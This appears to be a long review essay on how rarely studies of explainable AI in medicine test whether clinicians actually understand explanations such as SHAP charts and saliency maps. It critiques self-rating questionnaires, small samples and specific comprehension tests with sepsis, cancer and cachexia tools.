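Most studies of explainable AI in medicine do not test whether clinicians understand the explanations. Many involve no clinicians, and those that do usually ask them to rate their own understanding. Since 2024, several teams have shown how rarely studies test understanding by reviewing the literature systematically. They searched databases with fixed terms, screened the results by stated rules and recorded what each study measured.

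### Two questionnaires in 82 studies

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and screened 8,226 papers after removing duplicates. They excluded 6,880 based on the title and abstract, and most of the rest because they were not about healthcare. That left 274 healthcare papers. Of these, 84 did not include a user evaluation of the system, and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself. After further exclusions, 82 user studies remained, and 75 of these mainly involved people with medical training.

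These studies examined understanding more often than any other property, but only 33 of the 82 assessed it. Of those, 17 relied entirely on participants' reports of their own understanding. Only two used questionnaires to draw out participants' mental models, their picture of how the system works. One tested what people had learned from a chatbot that explains the causes of cancer to patients' relatives. The other compared the weight a coronary heart disease model gave each risk factor with the weight participants thought it gave. That comparison tests understanding because participants can get it wrong. But both studies are among the seven in the review whose participants were not mainly medically trained, so the review contains no study that used such a questionnaire to test clinicians.

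Morais and colleagues asked medical experts to name the three factors that had most influenced an AI system's cancer diagnosis, a question with a correct answer, and to explain the result in their own words. Most experts found the charts easy to read and could pick out the main factors, but still did not learn how the system had reached its diagnosis. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues cite this as evidence that understanding an explanation cannot substitute for understanding the model's behaviour.

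The review's appendix lists the measures each study used, and it shows no scored test for any of the remaining 13 studies of understanding. Most of these studies included interviews or open comments, so their evidence is probably also self-reported, though in more detail than a rating scale allows.

The true number of tests may be somewhat higher. The reviewers left out 19 studies that simulated the AI. Simulation suits experiments because it lets researchers choose in advance which outputs will be wrong. The reviewers' search also ended in May 2024, and some tests have appeared since.

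### What agreeing with a statement can show

The same appendix reproduces many of the statements that participants rated, usually on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some describe abilities that a clinician would need to oversee an AI system. One is about mistakes made by CORONET, a clinical decision support tool. The table pairs three of these statements with questions that would test the same ability.

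| Statement that participants rated | What someone could wrongly believe and still agree | A question with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The barplot with feature contribution is easy to interpret" | A bar of +15 for blood pressure shows how much treating it would help | Does this bar tell you what would happen if you raised the blood pressure? |
| "Based on the explanation I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | A high lactate always raises the score by the same amount | What will the model predict for this new patient? |
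| "I understand when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation in some cases" | The tool makes mistakes only with unusual patients | Which of these ten recommendations are wrong? |

Participants in a study of a diabetes tool rated the statement "The interpretations are clear, and I understand the reasoning". A doctor who has misread the explanation can sincerely agree with this, because her misreading makes sense to her and nothing in the questionnaire would show her that it is wrong.

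Suppose 50 of 100 clinicians misread an explanation. If 40 of those who read it correctly say they understand it, and so do 35 of those who misread it, researchers who rely on these answers will report that 75% of clinicians understood, when only 50% did. A clinician who says she understands has a 53% chance of having read the explanation correctly, compared with 50% for the whole group. Clinicians' saying they understand is good evidence that they do only if people who misread an explanation tend to notice, and researchers have to test them to find out whether they notice.

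Agreement can even be a sign of misunderstanding. In one study, which used SHAP among other methods, participants rated the statement "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality". SHAP values do not show what made a patient ill, so a psychiatrist who agreed because she thought they did would have raised the study's score for understanding by misinterpreting them.

The statements also vary so much that researchers cannot easily combine the results. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that most teams wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. Some statements measure several things. The reviewers counted "Explanations are useful to understand the reason for the system's prediction" as a measure of both usefulness and understanding. A participant who finds the system helpful might agree without thinking much about whether she could explain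 the prediction.

Better performance with the system also doesn't prove that its users understood it. In 23 of the 82 studies, researchers checked whether participants' answers were correct, for instance by comparing their diagnoses with confirmed ones. But a doctor who diagnoses 80% of patients correctly can improve by copying a model that diagnoses 90% correctly, without looking at its explanation.

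### Who took part

The 82 studies had 34.5 participants on average, but many were much smaller. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those 21 listed their sample size as a limitation. Samples this small give imprecise results even when the test is well designed. If 12 out of 16 clinicians read an explanation correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such clinicians who would do so runs from about 48% to 93%. A hospital could not tell from this result whether about half its clinicians would misread the explanation or very few would.

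It is also hard to tell which clinicians the results apply to. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues identified 116 groups of participants, such as residents and specialists within one study, and recorded only 9 as knowing both medicine and machine learning. The real number could be higher, because for most groups the original papers did not state how much participants knew about machine learning. The competence assumption is about ordinary clinicians. If some of the radiologists who understood a saliency map in a study also build such models, the result may not hold for a doctor who has never seen a saliency map. If the radiologists did badly, readers cannot tell whether an hour of training would have helped.

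### Favourable ratings in medical imaging

A more recent review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, covers only medical imaging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to November 2025 and included 51. They rejected 192 papers after reading the full text, most often because no health professional had evaluated the explanations (90 papers). Another 73 were rejected because they were not about medical imaging.

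The reviewers sorted the results by what each study had set out to measure, and recorded whether the explanations had helped.

| What the study measured | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
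| Preference between explanations | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row shows 25 positive results out of 33, but this is weaker support for the competence assumption than it appears, because the row combines ratings of how clear the explanation was with tasks that had correct answers. It also includes results from the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, and a clinician can find software easy to use without knowing why it flagged her patient.

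The studies in the safety row come closest to what a hospital needs to know, because they looked at whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Some deliberately included cases that the AI had got wrong. Only 6 of the 51 studies measured this directly, and only 2 of those 6 had positive results. Cabitza and colleagues ran both, using explanations they had designed to counter over-reliance. In one, clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Six studies are too few to show that ordinary explanations are unsafe, but they do show that good ratings for clarity and trust can't replace a safety test.

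Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and only eight as having a low risk. This is partly because of their own rule that any study with fewer than 10 clinicians counted as high risk. They acknowledge that the rule is somewhat arbitrary, but small samples are a real problem in these studies. About two-thirds had 10 clinicians or fewer, and the smallest had only one. In 21 of the 51 studies, researchers either had a few specialists inspect the explanations or surveyed clinicians' opinions, without measuring how clinicians used the explanations. Only four studies took place in real or nearly real patient care, and none measured whether patients did better.

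One of the eight low-risk studies compared 27 ophthalmologists' ratings of their own comprehension with their actual comprehension and found that the ratings were often too high. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that self-reports "systematically overestimate" comprehension and benefit, but their evidence does not support so strong a claim, since they cite only this study and one that tracked physicians' eye movements. Even without proof that self-ratings are always too high, researchers should test comprehension directly, because the ratings can be wrong and researchers cannot tell when from a survey alone.

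### Whether some kinds of explanation work better

The imaging review also compares types of explanation. Attribution methods, mainly saliency maps, appeared in 37 of the 51 studies. Clinicians often said they understood and trusted them, but the more rigorous studies mostly found little or no improvement in diagnosis over the AI's prediction alone. Example-based methods, which include counterfactuals and similar past cases, appeared in only 11 studies but had the most consistently positive results. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas a saliency map's coloured overlay lets them look passively.

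This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The reviewers' strongest example-based study had 118 participants, who preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of saliency map. The review counts these participants among its 861 clinicians, but they were not medical experts. The other studies averaged about 15 participants, and the two that found safety benefits had only 10 and 16.

Three studies of prostate scans show another difficulty, which is separating the effect of an explanation's type from the effect of its accuracy. Two of the studies each showed attribution maps to 10 radiologists. One group rated the maps poorly, and the other became no better at finding lesions. In the third study, 7 radiologists responded well to concept-based explanations, which describe the model's reasoning in clinical terms such as anatomical landmarks. The reviewers take this as a sign that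 the type of explanation matters. However, the radiologists who disliked the maps mainly complained that they marked the wrong places. Their low ratings may therefore reflect problems with those particular maps more than with attribution in general, and a concept-based explanation that named the wrong landmark might have done just as badly.

### Reviews that count approval and trust

In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 31 evaluations of clinical decision support from leading journals and conferences. Most had fewer than 25 clinicians, and they used surveys, interviews, focus groups and "think-aloud" sessions, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work. The review classes clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 evaluations, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

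Some of the neutral results look more worrying in detail. In a study of neurological disorders, clinicians who found the system more explainable tended to perform worse with it. The survey accurately lists clinicians' perceptions of this system as neutral, but a hospital would not learn of the problem from that label.

Another common approach is to check whether an explanation matches what clinicians expect. In one sepsis study that Gambetti and colleagues describe, physicians ranked the most important features of each case before seeing LIME's explanation. The explanation shared at least two features with the physicians' list in 69% of cases, and 78% of the physicians were satisfied. But this method rewards plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful to the model's reasoning. If a model diagnosed a brain tumour from the patient's eyeball, a saliency map that falsely highlighted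 the tumour would score better than one that correctly highlighted the eyeball. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 25 considered whether explanations contained what users expected, and only one measured whether explanations gave the reasons the model had actually used.

Technical researchers check faithfulness more often, but usually without clinicians. The review *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 62 studies, 16 of which measured how closely explanations matched the model's logic. Only 18 of the 62 explicitly reported feedback from physicians, and just 9 used surveys of their trust or agreement. Separate studies of faithfulness and of physicians' opinions cannot show how often clinicians correctly interpret a faithful explanation.

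For their review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024), Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues screened 778 papers and found only 10 that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had varying effects in two, and had no clear effect in the other three. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and their definitions of trust varied. One study of 13 radiologists used their confidence in their own readings as a proxy for trust. Another did not clearly report how it measured trust or how many clinicians took part. None of the ten explored how much trust would have been appropriate, so it is unclear whether the increases would have helped patients or led to over-reliance.

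Even studies that measure several outcomes tend to leave one out. Brown and colleagues looked at earlier studies in which clinicians evaluated a single type of explanation, and found that each failed to measure at least one of four outcomes: trust in the model, understanding of the model, understanding of the explanation, and the explanation's influence on the clinician. Without all four, researchers may learn that an explanation changed a doctor's mind but not whether the doctor understood it.

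### What self-ratings are good for

Asking clinicians to rate explanations is useful, especially when the ratings are low. If ten radiologists say they cannot make sense of a heat map, they are unlikely to use it well, and the developers can redesign it before paying for a larger study. Ratings can also show which of two layouts clinicians find less tiring, which only clinicians can judge. High ratings are less informative because clinicians may give them when they understand an explanation or when they mistakenly believe they do.

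Small studies are also a reasonable way to start. Clinicians are busy and expensive to recruit, and members of the public are easier to find but cannot stand in for them on medical tasks. Gambetti and colleagues say that tests with real experts on real tasks give the most realistic results but cost the most. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise teams that can find only a few clinicians to interview them thoroughly instead of calculating statistics from a handful of ratings. Ud Din and colleagues would accept opinion surveys while developers are still working out what clinicians need, but they want controlled experiments on diagnostic accuracy before a hospital uses the software, and trials in real care before regulators approve it. Problems arise when people use results from the first stage to answer questions that require the later stages.

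Tests also take more work to design, because researchers need to know the correct answers. Answers about the explanation are fairly easy to mark, since researchers know what a SHAP value means, for example. Questions about the model's behaviour are harder, because nobody may be able to say fully how a neural network reaches its outputs. But researchers can ask clinicians to predict what the model will do with a new patient, then run the model to check. They can also show clinicians past cases whose outcomes the researchers know, and ask which of the model's predictions were wrong.

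A few such questions would add only minutes to a survey, and researchers could then compare each clinician's self-rating with their answers to see whether those who feel most certain answer correctly. If Babic and colleagues are right about false understanding, clinicians who see an explanation will rate their understanding higher than those who do not, without scoring any better on the questions.

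## Tests of whether clinicians read explanations correctly

A few researchers have scored clinicians' readings of explanations against a correct answer, and the two clearest results differ widely. In a study of a sepsis tool, clinicians read SHAP values correctly 98% of the time. In a study of a cancer risk calculator, medical students asked what a SHAP value means scored about as well as they would have by guessing. The two groups answered different questions, which probably explains much of the gap.

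### Near-perfect scores on a sepsis tool

The high score comes from Watson and colleagues, who tested 15 nurses and 15 "providers" (a US term for doctors and others who diagnose and prescribe). Each clinician completed eight assessments using real patients' data, and saw the tool's screen with and without SHAP values. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. In all 240, they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result. All 30 clinicians preferred the screen with SHAP values.

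The reported 95% confidence interval, from 95% to 99%, is about what 240 independent answers would give. But the answers came from 30 people, and someone who misreads one chart may well misread the next. The five mistakes could have come from anywhere between one and five clinicians, so between 25 and 29 of the 30 read every chart correctly.

The 98% also depends on what counted as a correct interpretation, which the study's abstract does not define. A clinician asked which factor raised the score most could answer by finding the longest bar, but 98% would be remarkable if the question was whether treating the patient's low blood pressure would cut the risk by the amount shown. Scores this close to the maximum usually mean the questions were easy for the people answering them, so the score doesn't show how the same clinicians would do on harder ones.

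Some of the people who ran the test had also developed the tool, which is almost certainly the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Watson and at least twelve of the co-authors also co-wrote the ImmunoScore validation paper with Bhargava and colleagues, who write "we developed the Sepsis ImmunoScore" in a passage quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Could an Effective AI Sepsis Tool Soon Be Widely Commercially Available?* The FDA requires makers of sepsis software to show that users can interpret it, so a developer has an interest in a high score. Developers often run the first tests of their own products, so their involvement is no reason to dismiss the result, but it would be more convincing if an outside team had written the questions.

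### What medical students thought the numbers meant

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. They showed its predictions for fictitious patients to 69 medical students at UK universities and to members of the public, 94 of whom they included in the analysis. One patient was a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. The algorithm put her risk of stomach or gullet cancer at 31.9%.

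Every participant saw a SHAP chart and an explanation from a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which replaces only one of the patient's values with that of a healthy 40-year-old and measures how much the predicted risk changes. The developers of TREWS chose their stars in much the same way. Half the participants saw the Occlusion-1 results as a chart and half as text. For the woman with indigestion, difficulty swallowing has an Occlusion-1 value of 30.8 percentage points. Without that symptom, the algorithm would put her risk at about 1.1%, below the 3% threshold for referral in UK guidelines on suspected cancer.

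For each of four patients, participants first named the factor that mattered most according to the explanation. Among the students, 86% got at least three of the four right. On a new page, they then chose the best description of a factor's percentage from four options:

| Description, in simpler words | Correct for |
|---|---|
| How much the predicted risk changes when this factor returns to its baseline value | Occlusion-1 |
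| How important the factor is, taking account of different combinations of the other factors | SHAP |
| The portion of the predicted risk that goes with this factor | Neither |
| The average predicted risk of a patient who has this factor | Neither |

Participants had just been shown a note beside each explanation that gave the meaning of the percentages in words close to the correct answer. Even so, a typical student had only about a 24% chance of choosing the right description for SHAP and a 39% chance for Occlusion-1 (converted from the study's odds), compared with 25% for guessing. Students reliably beat chance on Occlusion-1, but the difference between the two methods could easily have been luck. The public did not reliably beat chance on either method.

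Raw scores on multiple-choice questions make people look more knowledgeable than they are, because some of them guess correctly. A standard correction subtracts the score expected from guessing, then divides by the largest possible improvement on guessing:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct answers and $k$ is the number of options. If 40% of answers to four-option questions are correct, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If everyone either knew the answer or picked an option at random, this means 20 people in 100 knew it and another 20 guessed correctly. The students' corrected scores were about 0.19 for Occlusion-1 and about 0 for SHAP.

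The SHAP result may be unfair to the students. SHAP divides a prediction among the factors, so "portion of the predicted risk" is a fair, if loose, description of a SHAP value, but the researchers marked it wrong. A student who understood SHAP might have preferred it to the official answer, which was vaguely worded. The same option is wrong for Occlusion-1, because the woman's six Occlusion-1 values add up to 108 points, more than her total risk of 31.9%.

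Rago and colleagues accept that the question may have been too hard, but they think poor scores on such simple descriptions cast doubt on how well people understand attributions in general. They also acknowledge that the medical students, who were 22 on average, may not represent experienced clinicians. Only two of the 69 had ever used a medical AI tool. Still, most of the students could name the top factor, and most could not say what its number meant. If Watson and colleagues mainly asked clinicians to find the most important factors, clinicians could score 98% and still not understand what the numbers mean.

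### Five levels of question

Test questions about explanations can be roughly ordered by difficulty. The examples below use the patient whose low blood pressure has a SHAP value of +15.

| What the person has to do | Example | Who has answered such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name the top factor | Which factor raised this score the most? | Medical students and the medical experts tested by Morais and colleagues, mostly correctly |
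| Read direction and size | Did blood pressure raise or lower the score, and what does 15 measure? | Medical students, with poor scores on size, and probably the sepsis clinicians |
| Reject a causal reading | Would raising the blood pressure cut the patient's risk by 15 points? | Nobody in these studies |
| Predict the model's output | What would the model predict if the lactate were normal? | General participants |
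| Spot a faulty model | Which of these two models should the hospital avoid? | Six clinicians who treat prostate cancer, and general participants |

The first two levels test whether someone understands the explanation, and the last two test whether they understand the model's behaviour. The causal question belongs with the first two, because a clinician only needs to know what a SHAP value is to reject a causal reading. The question is also easy to write and mark, so its absence is surprising. A clinician who gets it wrong might choose a treatment to improve a score.

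Interviews suggest other misreadings that researchers could test for. Some cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mistook a set of counterfactuals for a sequence of steps, when each was a separate alternative. Others could not tell where the thresholds in an IF–THEN rule came from.

### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers outside medicine often test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two such tasks, both from earlier work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from the case's data and any explanation provided. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes one input to get a different output. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses an easier version of the second task,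 in which an answer is correct if it gives the direction the output moves.

Researchers can mark these answers against the model's prediction for patient $x$, $f(x)$, or against the prediction that the explanation implies, $g(x)$. *Rules or Weights?* counts a match with either as a success. But scoring against $g$ tests whether the clinician read the explanation correctly, while scoring against $f$ also tests whether the explanation is a good guide to the model. Suppose the sepsis model predicts a 45% risk and gives lactate a SHAP value of 20. A doctor who subtracts one from the other will expect a risk of 25% once the lactate is hidden, but the model's actual prediction from blood pressure alone is 20%. She used the numbers on the chart sensibly, and her answer matches $g$ but not $f$.

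*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how the correctness of explanations affects people's ability to predict an AI's decisions. The researchers simulated an AI with a known decision rule, wrote explanations of varying correctness that looked like feature attributions, and asked participants to predict the AI's decisions. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who predicted accurately, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

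An average score can hide this kind of split. On questions with two options, a group averages 60% if everyone is right 60% of the time, or if one person in five is always right and the rest guess. In the second case, a hospital could rely on a few of its doctors to predict what the model will do, but it would have to test them individually to find out which.

Some participants in the same experiment predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it had used. People can therefore pass a harder test in the table without the knowledge that an easier one requires. A doctor might learn from experience which patients trigger an alert but be wrong about why. She could still predict the alerts correctly until she met a patient for whom the real reason and her imagined one led to different predictions.

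### Choosing the better of two models

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, asked clinicians a question at the hardest level. The six participants, all with expertise in prostate cancer, first watched a ten-minute video explaining SHAP bar plots, then answered ten questions. Four were true-or-false questions about the task and its data, and six were multiple-choice questions about a sample plot, such as which feature mattered most to the model and which features raised its prediction of survival. Anyone who made a mistake had to read a detailed correction before going on. Vallon and colleagues report no scores for this check, so it shows only that the participants had more preparation than most users of an alert would get.

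Each clinician then compared two SHAP plots for each of 36 patients, making 216 comparisons in all. The plots came from two models that predicted whether the patient would be alive ten years after treatment. The researchers had constrained one model to follow nine relationships that clinicians expect, for example that a more advanced tumour never raises the predicted chance of survival. The other model was not constrained in this way. The clinicians did not know how the models differed, and chose whichever plot seemed to show the better prediction.

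They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were also no more confident when they chose it, averaging 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.65 when they chose the other model.

Vallon and colleagues emphasise a more encouraging result, that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two plots for a patient differed more. Each extra unit of difference between the SHAP values raised the odds by about a third. They call this first evidence that clinicians can tell which model better matches clinical experience. The evidence is weak because it comes from six people and from pairs of models selected for having very different SHAP values, and even with those pairs the clinicians did no better than chance overall.

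But the plots may not have shown the faults. A model breaks the rule about tumour stage if its predicted survival goes up when the stage goes from 2 to 3. A plot for a patient at stage 3 shows how much his stage contributed to his own prediction, and that contribution may look normal even if the model breaks the rule. The researchers could see the faults because they changed one feature for thousands of patients and plotted the average prediction at each value. The clinicians therefore failed at least partly because each explanation covered only one patient. Comparing accuracy would not have exposed the faults either, since the two kinds of model performed about equally well.

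*Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a test that avoids this problem, designed for people who are not AI experts. Participants see five images that three models have classified identically, along with each model's explanations, and must choose the model that will be most accurate on new images. Only the explanations differ, so anyone who ignores them has a one-in-three chance of being right. To make the task solvable, the researchers selected images for which the more accurate models gave the more reasonable explanations. Clinicians cannot count on that pattern, as the model that highlighted an eyeball had correctly labelled the brain scan as cancerous.

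A third kind of question is whether the model relied on an input it should not have used, which *A Sim2Real Approach* calls the forbidden features task. A hospital could adapt this task to a sepsis alert by asking doctors whether the model had used their colleagues' orders for blood cultures. This would test directly for the weakness of the Epic Sepsis Model, and the developers could check the doctors' answers by changing the input and seeing whether the prediction changed.

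### Whether self-ratings match the scores

Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists as evidence against self-ratings. In their account, the ophthalmologists' comprehension varied across six types of AI output and often differed from their self-assessments.

The original study seems to have collected clinicians' ratings without testing their understanding. *Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a survey-based interview study. One investigator interviewed 27 clinicians (ten ophthalmic specialists, ten ophthalmic practitioners and seven oncologists) about AI analyses of scans that can reveal eye damage from cancer drugs. The clinicians rated the outputs on standard agreement scales, and the abstract mentions no questions with correct answers. Ud Din and colleagues describe the measure elsewhere in their review as self-assessment. The study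 is therefore poor evidence of a gap between ratings and scores. Its participants also broadly agreed that they did not know enough about working with AI and wanted more training, which does not suggest overconfidence.

Studies that collected both ratings and scores provide better evidence. The clinicians tested by Watson and colleagues said in every assessment that SHAP values had improved their understanding, including the five where they misread the values. Five cases are very few, but if everyone gives the same favourable answer, researchers cannot use it to identify who has misunderstood.

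The medical students in the study by Rago and colleagues rated their understanding of SHAP charts at 6.2 out of 10 on average. They gave Occlusion-1 about 6.8 as a chart and 6.7 as text. From the ratings alone, researchers would have concluded that students understood Occlusion-1 better, because the overall difference was statistically significant, but the students' test scores showed no reliable difference. A rating of about 6 is modest, though, and the students did understand part of what they saw. They may have been rating how easily they could find the important factors, which most of them did well.

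The interviews in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* show a similar mismatch, although they did not formally test understanding. Fourteen participants commented positively on how understandable the SHAP diagrams were, and one commented negatively. Yet seven showed some misunderstanding of the diagrams, such as confusion about what the SHAP values meant. At least six of those seven therefore misunderstood the diagrams without criticising their clarity, and some may have praised it.

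Self-ratings of understanding may be more informative when explanations are correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, participants who rated their understanding higher also predicted the AI's decisions better, but only when the explanations were fully correct. This finding was exploratory, and the study does not describe its participants as clinicians. If it holds for clinicians, surveys that rely on self-ratings would be less informative about their understanding of post-hoc explanations, which are often only approximately correct and so most need checking.

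Clinicians can also rate an explanation highly and still misjudge the AI's advice. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found that 33 physicians rated a written report with a box drawn around the suspicious area as the most understandable explanation, but that half the physicians trusted false diagnoses across the explanations tested. Similarly, the nurses and physicians surveyed by Brown and colleagues reported the clearest gains in understanding from attributions, the type of explanation whose numbers the medical students could not define. Neither study tested whether participants understood the explanations, so the physicians may have read them correctly and trusted the wrong diagnoses for other reasons.

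### Understanding the risk being explained

A clinician who reads an AI model's explanation correctly can still misjudge a patient if they misunderstand the risk estimate it explains. Doctors had trouble with such estimates long before AI. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it that gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. They had to say how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease.

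The chance that a person with a positive result has the disease is about 2%, because 1,000 people would include one with the disease and about 50 healthy people with positive results. Only 11 of the 60 people asked got it right, and the most common answer was 95%. In a study published in 2014, Arjun Manrai and colleagues asked 61 doctors and students in Boston the same question. Fourteen were right, and 95% was again the most common answer.

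Someone who answers 95% has confused the share of healthy people who test negative with the share of positive results that are correct. The second figure, the test's positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Clinicians could misread a sepsis alert in the same way. Suppose an alert catches 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 19% of the others.

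| Per 1,000 patients | Medical ward, 3% have sepsis | Intensive care unit, 20% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 24 | 160 |
| False flags | 184 | 152 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 51% |

A patient with the same measurements would get the same score and SHAP values in intensive care and on the ward, because neither the model nor its baseline has changed. A doctor who moved from intensive care to the ward could read every bar correctly and still expect half the flags to be right, when only about one in eight would be. To test for this mistake, researchers would need to ask doctors what share of flagged patients have sepsis, which is not part of any of the five levels of question about the explanation.

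## Interviews, surveys and observation of clinicians using AI

Many more researchers have asked clinicians about explanations, or watched them use AI, than have tested whether they understand the explanations. Interviews and observation cannot replace a test, but they can reveal obstacles that nobody thought to test for. For example, a doctor may know what a bar on a chart means but not know whether the measurement beside it makes sense.

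### A list that most of the doctors could not check

Cachexia is a potentially fatal syndrome in which patients lose muscle and sometimes fat. Doctors can currently identify it in people with cancer only after the wasting has begun. A European consortium is developing a deep learning model to detect it earlier in lung cancer patients, using PET/CT scans, which combine detailed X-ray images with a map of how much sugar each tissue uses. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Germany and Italy who were involved with such patients. Three worked in nuclear medicine, the specialty that interprets PET scans, and the others were mostly oncologists and palliative care doctors.

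Seven of the 13 said an explanation would be essential if the model warned them about a patient, and four said it would be nice to have. Some were unsure what an explanation was. One expected to learn which nutrients the patient needed, and another expected instructions for using the tool. The interviewers corrected these misunderstandings and asked again.

They then showed each clinician a SHAP-style explanation for an imaginary Patient X. It gave the five features that contributed most to the model's decision, with a percentage for each, and a longer list ranked by weight. The features were measurements of body parts, including hip and buttock muscles, the pancreas, and fat around the torso. The interviewers explained how to read the screen.

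Seven clinicians said they were familiar with the features, five said they were partly familiar, and one said he was not. Further questioning showed that much of this familiarity was only with the names. One clinician who had claimed to know every feature agreed that some were familiar only by name. Ten clinicians said the explanation did not enable them to judge whether the recommendation was valid. Two, both in nuclear medicine, said it did, and one did not comment. One of the ten said he could validate the result only in retrospect, once other signs had shown whether the patient had cachexia.

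The clinicians had difficulty because the list could include only the model's inputs, which are organ measurements that another program has extracted from the scan. Suppose the top feature is a small hip muscle. To judge whether that is a good reason to suspect cachexia, a doctor needs to know the muscle's normal size for the patient's age and build, how early the disease shrinks it, and whether the program has outlined it correctly. Nuclear medicine specialists look at such scans every day, but an oncologist may never have needed to consider the size of a hip muscle.

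The oncologist knows other things, such as whether the patient has been eating well or has just spent three weeks in bed, which could shrink a muscle without cachexia. But the list gives her no easy way to combine that knowledge with the measurements, and the specialists who can check the measurements usually don't meet the patient. One nuclear medicine specialist expected other doctors to read mainly the conclusion of his reports, so the oncologist might never read an explanation of the model's reasons further up the page. She couldn't then use it to tell patients why they needed treatment, which was one of the main reasons the clinicians wanted explanations.

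Developers could avoid the problem by using inputs that oncologists know, such as weight and appetite, but those may change too late for early detection, which is the reason for using scans. The sepsis alerts are easier to check because any ward doctor knows what a high lactate means. The near-perfect scores that Watson and colleagues found with a sepsis tool are therefore weak evidence of how an oncologist would cope with a list of organ volumes.

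The cachexia study relies on clinicians' accounts of their own abilities. The researchers did not test whether the two who felt able to judge the recommendation could do so, and some of the ten who felt unable might have done better than they expected. But the researchers suspected that interviewees felt they were being tested and wanted to seem competent. People in that position are more likely to exaggerate what they know than to hide it, so the ten admissions are more believable than the seven claims of familiarity.

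### When two explanations disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Researchers call this the disagreement problem, and it can arise even when every calculation is correct. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient with normal measurements. It adds 30 percentage points if lactate is high, blood pressure is low, or both, and 10 points if breathing is fast. For a patient with all three signs, the model predicts a 50% risk.

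| Method | High lactate | Low blood pressure | Fast breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return one value at a time to normal | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| SHAP, starting from normal values | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The first method gives lactate no credit because the low blood pressure keeps the risk at 50% without it. Blood pressure gets no credit either, because lactate has the same effect. SHAP splits the 30 points between them. A doctor who saw only the first list would think the alert was about the patient's breathing. To reconcile the lists, she would have to know what each method measures.

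Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care how they would respond to conflicting explanations. The clinicians saw a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs set off the hospital's existing alarm. For one patient, the main factor in the first explanation was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the second explanation didn't include it. For another patient, both explanations included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

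The conflicts did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. One nurse said she would probably take any warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding out what was wrong with the patient was her job. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and that they should consider it alongside everything else they knew. Whether the list starts with lactate or breathing hardly matters for this purpose, since a competent clinician will check both.

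But a clinician who uses explanations only as a prompt is not using them to check the model. Also, Rahman and colleagues chose two scenarios in which the model's predictions were correct, partly to ensure that clinicians would not dismiss a correct prediction over a flawed explanation. The interviews therefore provide no evidence about what clinicians would do if a false alarm came with one convincing explanation and one odd one. Disagreement between explanations would be most useful in that case, because it could make clinicians doubt the alert.

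Twelve of the 14 also said that they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. A clinician who sees two conflicting explanations may therefore favour the one that fits what she already believes. In practice she would usually see only one, because the hospital or the manufacturer would have chosen the method. If that explanation matched her expectations, she could not tell from the screen that another method would have given different reasons.

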